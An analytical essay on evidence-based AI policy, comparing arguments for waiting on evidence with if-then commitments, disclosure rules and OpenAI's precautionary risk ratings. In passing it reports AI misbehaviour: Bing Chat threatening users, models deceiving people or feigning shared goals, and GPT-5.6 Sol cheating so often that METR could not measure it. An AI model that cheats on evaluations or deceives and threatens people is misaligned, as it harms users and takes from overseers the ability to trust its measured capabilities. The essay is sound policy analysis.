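In September 2024, during a debate over SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, 17 researchers argued that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risk it addresses (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*). Many politicians and investors shared this view. The researchers' main reason is that lawmakers who don't understand a risk may do more harm than good. They want AI's risks measured against a baseline of existing tools such as search engines.

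In the meantime, Bommasani and colleagues call for more transparency and for an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of harm. But Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed that many people calling for evidence-based policy doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. It took them to imply that governments should leave such risks alone until they knew more.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave the fullest reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, where they argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study easily measured harms more than subtle or slow ones.

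A record without disasters can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded, and that these successes made engineers less willing to listen to warnings.

Casper and colleagues also compare today's debate with earlier ones. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy later argued much the same. They add that five of the 17 researchers had ties to technology companies that the article didn't disclose. Those ties are a good reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

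Tobacco and climate change show that people can use a demand for evidence to delay a law. Because both dangers proved real, these cases don't show how often early action turns out to be right. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives an example on the other side. The American government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, but it later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect because some leaders of AI companies draw attention to the risks. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* notes this but adds that they may be trying to gain influence over their own regulation.

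Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Uncertainty about an ingredient may be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner, since the label costs little and helps people find out what they are eating.

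The two groups could support many of the same laws, because Bommasani and colleagues apply their high standard only to highly committal policy. But they disagree about how to tell when that standard has been met. Bommasani and colleagues propose four milestones, the first of which is a classification of AI risks. Casper and colleagues call the milestones unworkably vague, and say that the AI Risk Repository arguably met the first one before the article proposing them came out. If nobody can tell when there is enough evidence, opponents of a law can always ask for more.

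### Deciding in advance what would trigger action

One solution is to agree on the trigger for action before anyone knows whether it will be met. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky explained how AI developers could do this. An if-then commitment requires certain protections to be in place if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability. In a later article, Karnofsky (2024) includes a promise to delay deployment if necessary. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until outside testers have failed to get past the safeguards.

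The best argument for these commitments is that people can agree on them while disagreeing about the future. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can accept the same rule, since the sceptic expects it to impose no burden. Bommasani and colleagues want something similar for governments, a "blueprint" that matches possible conditions, such as a new capability or a proven harm, to policy responses.

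Agreeing in advance also saves time. In the earlier example, suppose a real danger has a 20% chance of striking each year. Waiting one year for the evidence has an expected loss of 9 units, which is better than acting now. But if the government spends a second year arguing about how to respond, the chance of a strike before it acts rises to 36% and the expected loss to 0.3 × (36 + 10) = 13.8 units. So waiting is better than acting now only if the government has already agreed what to do.

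The weakness of if-then commitments is that people may move the threshold once a model reaches it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines that a cautious person in 2020 might have written a rule to pause AI development if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. The essay argues that companies should now pause because models have done such things or come close. This conclusion is too quick, because the imagined rule may have set the threshold too low and researchers have since learned more about which kinds of deception are dangerous. But a commitment is worthless if the developer can raise the threshold whenever a model crosses it.

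In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky argues that companies should release their risk policies early and improve them over time, as they do with products. This is sensible while the science is immature, but a company can also use revisions to weaken its policy. A commitment should therefore state which findings would justify changing the trigger, and someone other than the developer should have to approve the change.

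The trigger also has to be something a test can detect. METR couldn't produce a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because the model cheated so often. A rule that depends on such a measurement should specify what happens if the result is unclear. Otherwise, the developer will probably treat an unclear result as permission to continue.

### Rules that produce evidence

Waiting for clearer evidence is only worthwhile if someone is collecting it, and governments can pass laws to make sure someone does. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such laws, and lawmakers can pursue any of them without first deciding which risk is largest.

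Several of the goals are disclosure duties, which require developers to register their most advanced systems, assess the risks and report how people use them. Without such duties, companies may avoid writing dangers down for fear of lawsuits, as with incident reports. If every developer has to document its risks, a company can no longer protect itself by keeping no records. Courts could also compare one developer's records with those of its competitors, which would put a company that had barely looked for problems at a disadvantage. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues reviewed, including the United States, China and the EU, gave courts this power or fully required independent risk assessments.

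Whistleblower protection helps when a company's reports are false or incomplete. Employees often learn of a danger long before a regulator does, and a law can forbid the company from punishing them for reporting it. Casper and colleagues propose protecting people who report violations of the rules. But an employee may know of a serious danger that breaks no rule, especially where there are few rules, so a law should cover those reports too.

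Outside researchers need protection from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. To find out how easily a criminal could get past a model's safeguards, a researcher has to try it, and many companies' terms of service forbid this. A "safe harbour" would protect researchers who follow agreed rules and report what they find responsibly. The rules have to be strict enough that a criminal can't just claim to be doing research.

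Governments can also fund measurements that nobody else will make. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. They say surprisingly little is known about how criminals and other attackers use AI, and they suggest that policymakers tell researchers which kinds of evidence would be useful. They would also count an AI policy's effect on evidence as an advantage or disadvantage of that policy. Open-weight models, for example, are easier for researchers to study but harder to monitor than closed ones.

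Developers may object that these rules are a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules cost much less than bans and that the largest companies have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. This reply is convincing for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but less so for a small one. A law can exempt small developers by applying only to models that cost more than a certain amount to train. Training cost is a poor measure of danger, but it is good enough when a mistake leads only to some unnecessary paperwork.

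Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. A more serious problem is that a government could collect risk assessments for years without deciding what finding would make it intervene, so disclosure duties work best alongside if-then rules. The duties also have to cover the right events. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that incidents like the Hugging Face attack could go unreported under the EU's law if regulators interpret it too narrowly.

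### Protections that help whichever risk is largest

Some protections, such as screening orders for genetic material, are worth having even if the evidence turns out differently than expected. Narayanan and Kapoor call the ability to withstand harm and recover from it "resilience". Governments can help hospitals, schools and power companies find and fix flaws in their software. They can also hire more technical experts and build early-warning systems, which would be useful against many risks.

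Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. They argue that such limits create a single point of failure, because a society that relies on them has no other defence if someone steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. In their 2026 essay they add that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can delay access to powerful AI by a few months at most.

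Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. He thinks this could justify laws that stop companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a measure needs a stronger justification if it is based on harms that haven't happened, restricts people who aren't responsible for those harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't reject every precaution, and say that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

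The weakest point in the case for resilience is that much of the resilience doesn't exist yet. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have invested too little in it, and that many hospitals and power grids are at real risk. A defence that is still being planned can't protect anyone from a model that comes out next month. Delaying a model's release by a few months could therefore help a lot if a government used the time to fix vulnerable systems, but very little otherwise. Resilience also works best against harms that a society can recover from, which excludes human extinction.

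Specialised programmes are sometimes a better choice than general ones. Suppose a specialised programme prevents 50 units of harm if the government has picked the right risk and nothing if it hasn't, while a general programme prevents 20 units whichever risk proves largest. The general programme is better only if the chance of picking the right risk is below 40%. As evidence improves, more of the budget should go to specialised programmes.

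No compromise on open-weight models will satisfy everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that encouraging them would spread power and help defenders, but could make a superintelligent system impossible to contain. Restricting them would have the opposite effects. People with very different expectations agree on other policies. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* assumes that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor see the technology very differently, but they also recommend building government capacity that would be useful in many scenarios. Policies that both sides support are a good place to start, because a government can adopt them without first deciding who is right.

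### Two precautions by OpenAI

AI developers already make these decisions for individual models. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, and treated it as "High" risk in biology and chemistry. A model reaches this level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this. But OpenAI's earlier models had been close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model over it.

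The test results were mixed:

| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | No better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40% |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Best of the models, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Little-known practical knowledge | Above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
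| Ten very hard biology questions | 4 correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's o3 |

The last comparison favours the new system, because SecureBio, which ran the test, had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong. Seven outside experts also tried the system. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but it still made mistakes that could waste months of a less experienced person's work.

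OpenAI still released the system, but trained it to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon and had experts review suspicious ones. These precautions imposed a fairly small burden, mainly on biologists whose legitimate questions the system refused. Fortune (2025) quotes a member of OpenAI's staff who said that releasing the system without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for acting without proof. But an online review titled *ChatGPT Agent* criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had put its High-level security controls in place, and adds that outsiders could hardly check such a claim.

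OpenAI didn't say what evidence would have led it to drop the High rating. Low test scores could not have been enough, because the company treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. A trial with novices would have been more relevant. But even Active Site's trial, which ran the same summer, couldn't have shown that the safeguards were unnecessary, because its result was consistent with both no uplift and a large uplift.

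OpenAI took the second precaution with GPT-6 Astra. On 6 August, it concluded from a few days of test results and the opinions of experts that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's reasoning during training and tests. On 18 August, it still described the evidence as "preliminary" (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

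This time more tests could answer the question. On the rebuilt version of ExploitBench, which used 20 serious flaws made public between June and August, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold.

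If Astra had done well only on the original ExploitBench, and the experts had failed to get a working attack out of it, OpenAI would have had good reason to choose a lower rating. The decision would still have involved judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems and the published examples cover only a few. But the precaution turned out to be justified, because OpenAI would otherwise have worked on a Critical model under weaker security for another 25 days while it waited for the full results.

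In biology, by contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card repeats that there was no definitive evidence, and the company again chose the High rating as a precaution. A precaution like this can last indefinitely if nobody says what would end it. OpenAI or a regulator could name in advance a result that would end it, such as a trial that rules out a doubling of novices' success rate. The trial would have to be much larger than Active Site's, and researchers would have to repeat it as models improved.
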